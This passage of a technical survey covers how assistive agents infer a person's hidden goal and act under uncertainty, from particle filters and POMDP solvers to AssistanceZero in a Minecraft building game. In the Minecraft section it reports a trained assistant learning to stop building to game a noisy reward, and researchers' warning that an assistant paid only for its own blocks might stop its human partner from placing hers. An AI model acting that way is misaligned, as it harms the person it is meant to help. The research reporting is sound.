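The fixed-goal assistant gives an onion fetched long ago as much weight as a lettuce fetched just now. If she fetches ten onions and then decides on salad, she must fetch ten lettuces before its belief in soup falls back to 1/2. An assistant that allows for switching never becomes so sure. However many onions came first, one lettuce lowers its belief in soup to about 0.51 or less, and a second lowers it to about 0.12 or less. A designer who assumes a fixed goal therefore gains very little when the assumption holds (0.982 instead of 0.968) and can lose a great deal when it fails.

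The drawback of allowing for switches is that the assistant overreacts to mistakes. With β = 1, someone who still wants soup fetches a lettuce 9% of the time, and the assistant then loses nearly all its confidence that they want soup. Another onion brings that confidence back to 0.876. How much the assistant should forget depends on how often people change their minds in the task at hand, which can't be derived from the mathematics.

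Baker and colleagues found a less obvious problem with assuming a fixed goal. When a dot in their mazes turned away from the goal it had been approaching, the fixed-goal model could account for the turn only as carelessness. That model matched participants' judgments best with β = 0.5, which assumes noisier actions than the β = 2 that worked best for a model that allowed changes of goal. A model that can't represent a change of goal will therefore tend to overestimate how careless the person is, and so infer less from everything else she does.

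The fixed-goal model's judgments correlated with people's at 0.82, compared with 0.97 for the changing-goal model. In a second experiment, participants saw the whole path and then judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. The changing-goal model's correlation was 0.95, but the fixed-goal model's was only 0.57 because it has to give the same answer for every point on the path. A simple rule based only on the dot's latest step reached 0.96 in the first experiment and 0.91 in the second, so on most paths the earlier steps weren't needed to match people's judgments. The changing-goal model did better than this rule where the latest step fitted two goals and the earlier ones fitted only one of them. In a third experiment, the best match came from a model in which the dot stopped at a subgoal on the way to its final goal, so a detour doesn't always mean that the final goal has changed.

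Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) write in *I've Changed My Mind* that most research on inferring goals still assumes that a person's goal doesn't change. They argue that filters with short memories have a different problem when tasks overlap. For example, someone who chopped vegetables for a salad and now wants a stew has already done part of the work, and the robot needs to keep track of which part.

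Their cooking robot keeps several subsets of the person's past actions that might still be relevant, and adds every new action to all of them. As long as at least one subset fits a known way to make some recipe, the robot assumes that she hasn't switched recipes. If none fits, it infers that she has, and looks for past actions that could belong to her new recipe, dropping the most specialised ones first. With up to 30 recipes, it outperformed a recursive Bayes filter on three kinds of human behaviour. Some of that gain may have come from the robot choosing actions that would help reveal her goal, which the filter did not do. The test for a switch is also all or nothing, and the robot is given many ways to make each recipe but not every way, so an unusual cook could look like one who has changed her mind.

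### People who plan only a few steps ahead

In the Boltzmann model, each action is a little random, and this randomness is independent from one action to the next. Real mistakes are often connected. Someone who walks to the wrong room, finds the door locked and walks back has carried out one poor plan and then made another, rather than making twenty small slips.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, put the randomness in the planning. Their simulated person searches for a way to her goal, but she can consider only so many situations, a limit drawn at random. When she reaches the limit, she sets off towards a promising place she has found. She follows this partial plan until it ends or something unexpected happens, then plans again from where she is.

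Such a person can make a mistake that puts the goal permanently out of reach. In one of their games, each key can be used only once, to open a single door. A player who wants the blue gem uses her first key on the nearest door, without noticing that she needs two other keys to get further. Many older methods for recognising plans assume that the goal is always reachable, so they can't sensibly infer her goal once she is stuck, which is when she could use help.

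The researchers compared their method with a Boltzmann model and with eight people, who watched ten recorded games and guessed the player's goal as each game went on. Their method's guesses correlated with people's at 0.89, and the Boltzmann model's at 0.51. In one game, the player picked up a key, then turned back for a second one that was needed only for the blue gem. People switched their guess to the blue gem when she turned back, but the Boltzmann model still gave the yellow gem a high probability, even though the researchers had given it the whole game before it computed its values. The model treats mistakes as random slips, which makes undoing the last few moves fairly likely.

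The pilot was small, with eight people, and the method wasn't the most accurate on every task. On a task with 20 possible cyber-attacks as goals, the Boltzmann model with advance access to the data identified the right goal every time from the halfway point on, while the planning model stayed at 87%. A version without that access did no better than chance because its planner never converged on such a large problem. On recordings of five real players, the planning model had the right goal at the three-quarter mark 79% of the time in the gem game, which has three goals, and 73% of the time in a game where players use blocks to spell one of five words.

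This model cannot represent a simple slip, because once the person has a plan, she carries it out exactly. If her hand lands on the wrong key, the assistant has to explain it as part of some strange plan or as an error in its own observations. The benefit is that a few actions can be strong evidence, because each one implies that she chose a whole plan.

### Learning the behaviour model from records

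A designer may train a model to predict what people do without relying on a theory of how they plan. The model learns P(a | s, θ) from recordings of people doing the task, including habits that no reward function captures, such as always getting out the chopping board first. In the Minecraft building game, Laidlaw and colleagues found that models trained this way predicted people's moves far better than models that maximise reward.

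Imitation has two weaknesses where inverse planning is strong. An imitated model is reliable only in situations like those in its recordings, and when it predicts many steps ahead, small errors can accumulate because each wrong prediction leads to a situation less like the recorded ones. Imitation also requires knowing what each recorded person was trying to do. Laidlaw and colleagues solved this by giving their players a blueprint to build from, but records of ordinary life rarely include the person's goal.

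Unhelkar (2020), in *Effective Information Sharing for Human-Robot Collaboration*, tried to reduce the need for such labels. His model treats the factors behind a person's decisions as hidden while it learns from the records. The developer can add whatever she knows, such as labels for part of the data or the times when the person's behaviour changed.

Another option is to give the robot several ready-made policies for each goal, since there is usually more than one reasonable way to reach it. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) does this, and takes the probability of an action under a goal to be the average of its probabilities under that goal's policies. This keeps the robot from treating an equally good alternative as a mistake. But the average always weights the policies equally, so the robot doesn't learn from the person's first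 few actions which way of working she favours.

### Beliefs too large to list

The belief is a single number when there are two dishes and a short list of probabilities when there are 30 recipes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had only three gems to consider in their key game, but they also had to consider every plan the player might be following, and there are too many plans to add up the probabilities of them all.

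They used a particle filter, which replaces the full list with a limited number of guesses, called particles. Each particle is a goal together with a partial plan for reaching it. When the player moves, the computer extends each plan by a step if necessary, multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of what it observed given that particle's goal and plan, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The computer's belief in a goal is the total weight of the particles with that goal. Occasionally, the computer drops particles with very little weight and copies the better ones. Ten particles per goal were enough in most of their tests.

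A goal without any particles has probability zero, and multiplication can't raise it above zero. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore included an optional step that brings back discarded goals if they are close to what the player has just done. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) goes further and uses no fixed list of goals. If someone stacks a block marked *i* on a block marked *n*, the filter adds words this suggests, such as "pink", as candidates. If they then put a *t* on top of the *p*, "pink" loses most of its weight.

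Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, did this for a robot arm in a kitchen, using a language model to suggest possible goals. After the person steers the arm to open the oven, the next suggestions might include putting food in it. The robot weights each goal by how closely the person's joystick movements match the movements it would make to reach that goal. They describe the traditional method, which uses a fixed list of goals, as a particle filter that never revises its initial candidates. In a study with 12 participants, the open-ended version reduced the time people spent steering and increased their satisfaction.

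*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) represents guesses about the hidden state as short computer programs, which can express an intention like "put the plates down before the cups". It scores each program by how well it explains a demonstration from a planner of limited ability.

However a system finds its candidate goals, their weights add up to 1. A goal can therefore reach a weight of 0.9 just because the other candidates are worse. Fu and colleagues' robot guards against this by handing full control back to the person if her movements don't fit any of the candidates.

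Another way to save space is to break the belief into parts. The Minecraft game has far too many possible houses to list, but its grid has only 1,100 locations, each holding one of ten block types. Laidlaw and colleagues store a probability for each type at each location, which takes 11,000 numbers. This loses information about how the blocks at different locations depend on each other. If a wall will be either all stone or all wood, with equal probability, the stored belief is one half for each material at every location, the same as for a random patchwork of the two.

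Those 11,000 numbers come from a recurrent neural network that reads the actions in order and keeps a running memory of them. The researchers generate games in which a simulated person has a known goal, and train the network to predict this goal from what has happened so far, without giving it Bayes' rule. Its penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the true goal.

The two-dish example shows why this works. Simulate a great many people with β = 1, half of whom want soup, and pick out those whose first item is an onion. Of these, 88.1% want soup. If the network answers *p* whenever it sees a first onion, its average penalty is

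−0.881 · log p − 0.119 · log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.881, exactly the answer from Bayes' rule. In general, the best possible network would give the correct belief after any sequence of actions. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) reports that trained networks often come close to this ideal in practice, although no theorem known to its authors guarantees it.

A designer can also leave out the prediction and train a recurrent network only to earn reward. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that such a network learns to carry a belief implicitly in its memory, while related methods produce an explicit approximate belief and feed it to the policy. *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (2021) compared the two for agents that have to adapt to others and found that the implicit version did worse.

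Networks are fast and can handle problems that are far too big for a list, but their beliefs are harder to rely on. One problem is calibration. If the assistant's beliefs are calibrated, the person wants soup on 90% of the occasions when the assistant is 90% sure of it. An exact filter is calibrated whenever its behaviour model and starting belief are right, but a network can be poorly calibrated just because of how it was trained. Laidlaw and colleagues found that their network's predictions were biased towards the houses it had been trained on most recently, and they had to add a term to the training penalty to keep its new predictions close to its earlier ones. Researchers can check calibration on simulated people, whose goals they know, but the results are weak evidence about real people who behave differently.

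With the network, we also lose any account of where a number came from. Suppose an assistant has started on the wrong dish. With an explicit filter, an engineer can go back through the items the person fetched, find that a lettuce counted for too much, and correct its probability or lower β. If she learns that this household eats soup four nights in five, she can change the starting belief from 0.5 to 0.8 without changing anything else. The network's weights combine the starting belief, the behaviour model and the updating, so either correction probably requires retraining it on different simulated people.

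## Choosing actions while the hidden state is uncertain

Once the person in the two-dish example has fetched an onion, the assistant's belief in soup is 0.881. It can commit to soup, wait and watch, ask her, or probe, which means acting partly to see how she reacts. Committing early and waiting are both risky. In *MindZero* (2026), a helper watches someone assemble two coloured blocks. If it works out the person's goal late, it has little time left to help, and if it settles on a wrong goal early, it helps with the wrong thing until it revises its belief.

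### One value for every option

Suppose two turns are left and she has gone idle, so the assistant learns nothing more by watching. If its belief in soup is *p*, committing to soup gives a reward of 5 with probability *p* and −5 otherwise, for an average of 10*p* − 5. At *p* = 0.881, that is 3.81. Asking gives a reward of −1, but the assistant can then commit to the right dish on the last turn for a reward of 5, making the total 4. It should therefore ask. The two options are equal at *p* = 0.9, so the assistant should commit to soup above 0.9 and, by symmetry, to salad below 0.1.

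The general rule behind these sums is the Bellman equation for beliefs:

V(b) = max over a of [ R(b, a) + γ · Σ_o P(o | b, a) · V(b_o) ]

V(b) is the most reward the assistant can expect from belief *b* onwards. R(b, a) is the immediate reward of action *a*, averaged over the hidden state. The sum covers everything the assistant might observe next, such as her answer or the item she fetches, and b_o is the belief it would hold after observing *o*. (The visible state is left out to keep the formula short.) The equation has no separate term for information, so a question or a probe scores well only if it leads to beliefs with higher values.

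The table compares the options at two beliefs, counting only the assistant's own rewards. The third row shows the case where, instead of being idle, she fetches one more item, with β = 1, before the last turn.

| Option | Value at belief 0.5 | Value at belief 0.881 |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to soup now | 0 | 3.81 |
| Wait while she is idle, then commit | 0 | 3.81 |
| Wait while she fetches one item, then commit | 2.88 | 3.81 |
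| Ask, then commit | 4 | 4 |

The 2.88 comes from the 75.5% chance that she fetches an onion or a lettuce. Either one makes the assistant 88.1% sure of a dish, so committing to that dish is worth 3.81. A bowl leaves the assistant unsure which dish it is.

### What information is worth

The value of information is how much it raises the assistant's expected score. Her answer is worth 5 points at belief 0.5, 1.19 at 0.881, and 1 at 0.9, where its value equals the points deducted for asking.

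At belief 0.881, seeing one more item has no value, because nothing she could fetch would make the assistant prefer salad. An onion or a bowl would leave soup as the better choice, and a lettuce would bring the belief back to 1/2, where the two dishes are equally good.

Many systems choose questions by a different measure, expected information gain. This is the average fall in the entropy of the belief,

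H(b) = −Σ_θ b(θ) · log₂ b(θ)

which is one bit for two equally likely dishes and zero for certainty. At belief 0.881, the entropy is 0.53 bits, and one more item would remove 0.16 of them on average, although it is worth no points. Asking whether she prefers red bowls or blue ones could remove a full bit of doubt about her tastes and still be useless for choosing a dish.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) criticises information gain on these grounds, and because it ignores the burden a question places on the person. Its assistant, REVOIR, asks a question only if the expected reward of acting after her answer, minus a penalty for the question and the answer, is higher than the value of acting now. It estimates both values with a language model. To estimate the first, it draws a possible intent from its belief,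 simulates her answer, updates the belief and scores the best action it can then find. It repeats this for several intents and questions.

The value of acting now includes any correction she might make afterwards, which can remove the reason to ask. Suppose that in the two-dish example she could redirect a wrong start, losing 2 points in total. Committing at even odds would then earn 5 points half the time and 3 the other half. The average is 4, the same as asking, and at every other belief committing would be better. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found the same pattern with simulated users in a question-answering task. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often calculated that asking a question had no advantage over answering straight away.

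A designer may also want to know whether inferring the hidden state is worth the trouble. Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017), in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, measured this for a car changing lanes on a freeway. They compared a planner that knew every driver's hidden state with one that assumed all drivers were the same. The large gap between the two is the most that any inference method could gain. In the two-dish example at even odds, the corresponding values are 5 and 0, and an assistant that asks recovers 4 of those 5 points.

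### Assuming that the doubt will clear up

The Bellman equation is hard to solve because V is needed for every possible belief. The simplest shortcut, QMDP, needs only the solution of an ordinary MDP for each value of θ:

Q(b, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) · Q(s, a; θ)

Q(s, a; θ) is the value of taking action *a* now and acting with full knowledge of θ afterwards. The formula averages these values over the current belief. This assumes that the assistant will know θ after one step, so the average never underestimates the expected reward the assistant can achieve.

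In the two-dish example, QMDP values waiting at 5 whatever the belief, because it assumes that the assistant will know the dish on the next turn. It values asking at only 4, because asking uses up a point and leads to the same assumed knowledge, so the assistant never asks. If she is idle and the belief is 1/2, the assistant waits, reaches the last turn knowing no more than before, and earns 0, whereas asking would have earned 4. With ten turns left, it would wait nine times. At belief 0.881, the same mistake loses only 0.19 points, because the assistant ends up committing to soup anyway.

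*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) argued that this weakness of QMDP, also called hindsight optimisation, matters little when a person and a robot steer an arm together. The person moves the joystick all the time, so the robot gets evidence about her goal without seeking it. People also tend to get frustrated when a machine keeps questioning them.

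A robot using QMDP can help before it knows which object the user wants. If several objects lie ahead of the robot's hand, moving forward helps with all of them, so the robot does so even when they are equally likely. If the hand is directly between two objects, no movement helps with both, and the robot holds back until the user's steering favours one. The usual alternative, predict-then-blend, picks the most likely object and adds more help as the prediction becomes more certain.

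The robot updates its belief only from her joystick input, not from the arm's movement. Otherwise, its own drift towards the cup would count as evidence that she wanted the cup, and it would drift there faster.

Ten participants used both systems to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster and used the joystick less with QMDP, yet they tended to prefer predict-then-blend, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer QMDP). With so few people, this preference wasn't statistically significant. Participants felt less in control with QMDP, and some of those who preferred blending had often steered against the robot. The robot's cost function already penalised departures from the person's command, but this penalty evidently didn't account for everything that bothered them.

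In a harder task, participants did prefer QMDP. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, had people steer a fork to one of several bites of food on a plate. A system that waited for a confident prediction took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident, and helped only 31% of the time. QMDP turned the fork to the right angle and moved it towards all the bites from the start, which was the most tedious part to do by hand.

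QMDP assumes that uncertainty disappears after one step, and in some problems this is true. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac extend QMDP to two players, with one uncertain step followed by play in which both know the goal. In their class of games where the human can signal any goal without giving up reward, this method solves the whole game exactly.

### Keeping the belief in the plan

If the person may be idle or ambiguous, the planner has to account for what information it will and won't have later. In the two-dish example, each plan is a straight line on a graph of value against belief. If p is the probability that the person wants soup, committing to soup gives 10p − 5, committing to salad gives 5 − 10p, and asking first gives 4 at every belief. V is the highest line at each belief. With more turns, the number of plans grows very quickly, but most of their lines are never the highest at any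 belief that matters.

Point-based solvers exploit this by keeping only the lines that are best at a sample of beliefs. SARSOP, published in 2008, concentrates its sample on beliefs that the assistant would reach by acting nearly optimally. For example, starting from 1/2, her onions can raise the belief in soup to 0.881 and then 0.982, but no sequence of items brings it to 0.7, so the solver can ignore 0.7. SARSOP computes a complete policy in advance, so the assistant only has to look up what to do. Researchers have used it to choose actions that account for human trust and, as Javdani and colleagues recount, to steer around pedestrians. In the pedestrian work, planning for all of a pedestrian's possible destinations worked better than planning for only the most likely one.

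Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, used SARSOP to plan for an agent that can receive suggested actions from an adviser, such as a human operator, who knows something useful about the task but may give poor advice. The adviser is Boltzmann-rational, and the agent doesn't know whether the rationality parameter β is 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10. The agent keeps a joint belief about the adviser and the world, and asking for advice is one of its available actions. The designer can penalise asking or limit how often the agent does it.

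In Tag, a simulated game, the agent chases a target that keeps moving while the agent asks for advice. An agent with no adviser earned −10.8 per round. The table compares an agent that assumed the adviser's reliability was β = 5 with one that learned it.

| True adviser | Agent that assumes β = 5 | Agent that learns β |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (random) | 21.6 questions, reward −15.0 | 0.3 questions, reward −11.3 |
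| β = 5 (good) | 3.5 questions, reward −7.3 | 3.2 questions, reward −7.4 |

An agent that learns the adviser's reliability loses almost nothing when the adviser is good and avoids many useless questions when the adviser is bad. A third agent assumed that reliability could change. It adapted faster when a good adviser became a poor one, but it asked a random adviser 5.8 questions per round because it never ruled out that the advice had improved.

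In RockSample, where a rover looks for valuable rocks, each question lost the rover one point. The agents that learned the adviser's reliability never asked anything, even when the adviser was almost perfect. An agent that assumed the adviser was good did ask, and with an adviser of β = 10 it scored 11.8 instead of the 10.2 it would have scored alone. The learning agents may still have planned correctly. If the starting belief gives enough weight to poor advisers, the expected benefit of a first question is smaller than the penalty, so the agent never asks and never finds out how good the adviser is. The starting belief can therefore matter a great deal when asking carries a penalty.

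For problems too large to solve in advance, the assistant can search from its current situation. POMCP, a method from 2010, runs many simulations, each with a hidden state drawn from the assistant's belief. It builds a tree whose nodes are histories, which are sequences of actions and observations. Within the tree, it favours actions with high average returns but also tries those it has rarely tested. Once a simulation leaves the tree, it usually picks actions at random to get a rough estimate of the return. Each simulation adds a node and updates the averages along its path.

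The simulated assistant chooses actions using only the history, not the hidden state drawn for that run. In the two-dish example with an idle person and even odds, about half the simulations draw soup and half draw salad. If the assistant waits, both kinds of simulation reach the same node, where committing to soup gives a reward of 5 in half of them and −5 in the other half. If it asks, each answer leads to a different node, and committing to the dish named gives 5 at both. With enough simulations, the average reward settles near 0 for waiting and near 4 for asking, so POMCP accounts for the value of asking, which QMDP misses.

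Natarajan, Xue and Gombolay (2023), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality*, adapted POMCP to a game in which a person steers a robot across a frozen lake. Both see the slippery squares imperfectly. The robot can let the person's move stand, interrupt it or override it, with or without an explanation, and she can comply or resist. The robot can't observe how likely she is to comply, so it learns a distribution over that probability and samples from it in the search. In a pilot with six people, teams scored higher with this robot than with one that followed a fixed rule, but the sample is too small to say much about people in general.

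### Acting to see how someone reacts

The assistant can also make the person's next action more informative. Suppose it gives each of the two dishes a probability of 1/2 and puts out a bowl, with no penalty for doing so. The person then has no reason to fetch a bowl, so she must choose between the onion and the lettuce. Whichever she takes, the assistant becomes 88.1% sure of one dish, which raises the value of waiting from 2.88 to 3.81. Asking is still slightly better, with a value of 4, but putting out the bowl would be better if the penalty for asking were 1.5 points instead of 1.

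Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, planned such probes for a self-driving car that doesn't know whether another driver is paying attention. The car assumes that the driver maximises a reward of her own in response to its movements, and that a distracted driver gives less weight to avoiding collisions. From this it predicts how each kind of driver would react. It then chooses movements by a reward with two parts:

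H(b_t) − H(b_{t+1}) + λ · r_task

The first term is the drop in entropy from one step to the next, and r_task covers ordinary driving goals, such as avoiding collisions. The weight λ sets how much these goals count relative to gaining information.

The car found probes that nobody had programmed but that human drivers would recognise. It edged into the other driver's lane, braked slightly in front of her, and inched into an intersection. An attentive driver would react to each probe sooner or more strongly than a distracted one. Eight people drove in a simulator, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The car identified their state more accurately when it probed than when it only watched. It also probed less aggressively once drivers seemed distracted, for example by returning to its own lane.

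Sadigh and colleagues chose λ, the exchange rate between bits of information and reward, by experiment, whereas the Bellman equation needs no such rate. Their objective rewards the car for learning that a driver is distracted even if the car would have stayed in its lane anyway. They claim only to have estimated the hidden state better, not to have solved the POMDP better. They didn't test whether people accept being probed. They note that a cautious driver might become more aggressive in response, which their model can't represent because it treats the driver's state as fixed.

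Planning a probe was slow even for one driver, because the car had to optimise its own movements and the driver's reaction together. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, instead predicted people's reactions with a neural network that models how people with different personalities walk through a crowd. Their robot could then probe tens of people at once. In simulation, probing reduced the error in its personality estimates by 29.2% and its uncertainty by 79.9%, compared with passive observation. The two figures use different scales, but a belief can become much more certain without becoming much more accurate. Ji and colleagues also toned down the robot's movements to keep people comfortable, which reduced the information it gained.

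### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

All these planners must be given a model of the person and a manageable belief. In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, the recurrent network described earlier supplies the belief, so the planner depends on that network's predictions. Their method, AssistanceZero, was the first to solve assistance games at anything like this scale.

The person sees the house she is meant to build, but the assistant sees only the world and her actions. Each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Over 20,000 actions exist in principle, although most are impossible at any given moment. A correct placement or removal earns both players 1 point, and an incorrect one loses them 1 point. People designed the houses in Minecraft, and the researchers kept some back for testing. Some help, such as digging out the foundation, requires little knowledge of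 the house, while adding decorations requires a lot. The players can't talk, so the assistant can learn only from what she builds and how she reacts to what it builds.

Laidlaw and colleagues first held a simulated person's behaviour fixed, which turns the game into a POMDP, and trained an assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected, without building a separate model of the goal. It easily learned to build a house when it could see the goal, but as an assistant it gave no useful help.

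The expected reward for placing a block suggests why. A block that is right with probability *q* is worth q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, so the assistant should place it only if *q* is above one half. Early in training the network can't predict the house, so nearly every block it places loses points on average. The reward is also noisy, because it includes the simulated person's successes and mistakes, and because even a sensible guess is sometimes wrong. The assistant learned to stop building because that was the easiest way to improve its score despite the noise.

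The researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks and adding a training signal for correct ones, which helped slightly. They warn that the first change could be dangerous, because an assistant that earns nothing from the human partner's blocks may do better by stopping her from placing them.

### Searching with a predicted person and a predicted goal

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It builds on AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero can look ahead because it knows the rules and can tell who has won. An assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which blocks belong in her house, so AssistanceZero's network predicts both. It has four outputs, called heads:

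| Head | What it predicts | What training compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The probability of each assistant action | How often the search chose each action |
| Value | The total reward still to come | The reward that actually followed |
| Goal | The probability of each block type at each location | The true house |
| Human action | The probability of each action she might take next | What she did |

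Each simulated line of play starts from the present history *h*. The search picks the assistant action *a* with the highest

Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a))

Q(h, a) is the average return of action *a* in earlier simulations, and π(a | h) comes from the policy head. N(h) is the number of choices made so far at this history, and N(h, a) is the number of those that were *a*. The second term favours actions with a high π(a | h) that the search has rarely tried, and *c* sets its weight.

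The search then draws her action from the human-action head, computes the next state of the world, and estimates the reward by averaging over the goal head's predictions. It continues until it reaches a history it hasn't visited, uses the network to evaluate it, and passes that value back up the tree. After the simulations, the assistant favours the actions that the search tried most often.

Because each new history gets a new goal prediction, the search can in principle identify moves that will improve its goal predictions. POMCP draws one hidden state for each simulation, whereas AssistanceZero averages over all possible hidden states at every step. AssistanceZero also evaluates the assistant's block using the belief held before the human's reply, and her block using the belief held after it. Her move is evidence about the house, but using a randomly drawn reply to evaluate a block the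 assistant had already chosen would only add noise to the estimate.

The results come from 1,000 games with unseen houses and a simulated person who imitated human players. "Her actions" in the table are blocks placed or broken.

| Assistant | House completed | Her actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with the best adjustments | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
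| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the pair finished more of the house while the human did about a fifth less work. The trained assistant does equally well if it skips the search and follows the policy head alone, building 27.3% of the house. Its advantage over PPO therefore comes from training, where the search gave the policy head better actions to copy, rather than from extra computation during play. Memory was also essential, since a version whose network saw only the current state had a share of −0.6%, meaning that it did slightly more harm than good.

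### Which simulated person to train with

An assistant trained with a simulated person may be useless to a real one, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the human partner. They trained two to maximise reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. They trained three more to imitate recordings of people playing alone or with a human helper, one on each kind of recording and one on both. The last three used piKL, which runs a tree search guided by one of the imitation models to find moves that earn reward but are close to what a person would probably do.

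Five people played the 18 recorded games. The table gives one or two examples of each kind of model. Its imitation and piKL models are the ones built from all the recordings. Prediction error is the average of −log *p* over moves in recorded games without a helper, where *p* is the model's probability for the move the person made.

| Model of the person | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes, alone |
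|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real participants | – | 80% |

The reward-maximising models built far too efficiently, while the imitation model fell far behind as its errors accumulated. piKL was slightly less accurate on single moves but built at nearly the human pace.

The researchers then trained one assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with piKL models generally helped most, and those trained with the two reward-maximising models helped least. A useful model of a person apparently has to predict long-run behaviour accurately, as well as the next move. For the final assistant, the researchers chose the piKL model based on all 18 games.

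### Against imitation, and with real people

Most commercial assistants start from imitation, so Laidlaw and colleagues built two assistants of this kind for the game. The first learned to predict a builder's next move from 10,000 simulated games without seeing the goal, much as a code-completion tool predicts the next line. The second started from the first one's network and then learned to copy an experienced human helper. With the piKL person, the second assistant built 2.9% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 241, while AssistanceZero built 26.0% and reduced them to 179.

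The comparison puts imitation at a slight disadvantage. The human helper appeared in only half of the 18 recorded games, while AssistanceZero could practise in as many simulated games as the researchers could run. More recordings might have narrowed the gap. The researchers also didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually follows imitation in training chatbots, because it's hard to judge which of two single moves in a building game, such as a step left or a step up, is more helpful.

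Sixteen people then played the game. Each practised building a house, then built it four more times: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. The order varied to balance out the effects of learning. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Its response to corrections impressed several participants. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would remove the others.

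No one programmed that response, but a network trained to predict whole houses can learn the two regularities behind it. Removing a block is strong evidence that the block doesn't belong. Because real houses tend to have level walls, it is also evidence about the blocks beside it.

The assistant learned its responses from one fixed model of the person, which doesn't adapt its style to the assistant over time. The human habits in that model come from five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. All the results come from one game, which has an exact goal (a blueprint) and a simple measure of success (a count of blocks), both of which are rare in real tasks.

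Nguyen-Hien and colleagues argue that solvers of this kind can't handle conversation, because nobody can list every possible sentence or every goal it might express. AssistanceZero, for example, needs a number for each action and each part of the goal. REVOIR uses a language model to propose a few intents, questions and actions at a time, instead of searching deeply. On a household planning task with simulated users, it satisfied 56–59% of their preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It did this even though its internal model of the user differed from the simulated user.

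However, REVOIR calculates the value of each question as if it will act right after getting the answer. If two answers together would settle what the partner wants but neither alone would change the decision, it assigns no value to asking the first question.

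## People who reason about the assistant in return

Someone cooking alone in the two-dish example chooses each item for what it is worth to her. If she knows the assistant will commit to a dish as soon as it sees what she fetches, her choice also steers the assistant. As calculated earlier, the onion is then worth 7 instead of 2 when she wants soup, while the bowl is still worth 1. With β = 1, she fetches the onion 99.8% of the time, up from 66.5%.

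How much her behaviour changes depends on what the assistant already believes. Suppose it starts out 99% sure of soup and interprets her actions as those of someone cooking alone. Seeing her fetch a lettuce would lower its belief only to 93%, so it commits to soup whatever she fetches. Since she can't influence its choice, only the items' own worth matters to hers, and she is back to fetching the onion 66.5% of the time. The behaviour model therefore needs the assistant's belief as an input, along with the state and θ.

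Researchers call a person pedagogic if she acts partly to inform the assistant, and literal if she acts as though it weren't there. A literal assistant assumes she is literal, while a pragmatic assistant assumes she is pedagogic.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small game about office supplies to prove that acting like an expert isn't always the best way to teach. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person makes two items while the assistant watches, and then the assistant makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

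If she were alone, two paperclips would be worth 2θ, two staples would be worth 2(1 − θ), and one of each would be worth 1. One of each is never worth more than the better of the other two options, and it ties with them only at θ = 1/2, so an expert never needs to choose it.

A literal assistant that sees two staples concludes that θ is somewhere below 1/2. Its average estimate is 1/4, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 1/2 and makes 50 of each, which is worth 50 instead of 45. She can work all this out in advance:

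| She makes | The assistant then makes | Total worth to her |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 1 + 50 = 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

Making one of each beats making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), or θ > 41/92 (about 0.446). It beats making two paperclips when 51 > 92θ, or θ < 51/92 (about 0.554). She should therefore make one of each when θ is between these thresholds. At θ = 0.49, for example, making one of each instead of two staples lowers the value of her own items by 0.02 but raises the value of the assistant's output from 45.9 to 50.

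Knowing that she does this gives the assistant no reason to respond differently. If she chooses one of each, the assistant can now infer that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, and its best response is still 50 of each. The two policies are therefore best responses to each other. However, her teaching raises the average total over all values of θ only from 69 to about 69.3, because it matters only when she is nearly indifferent.

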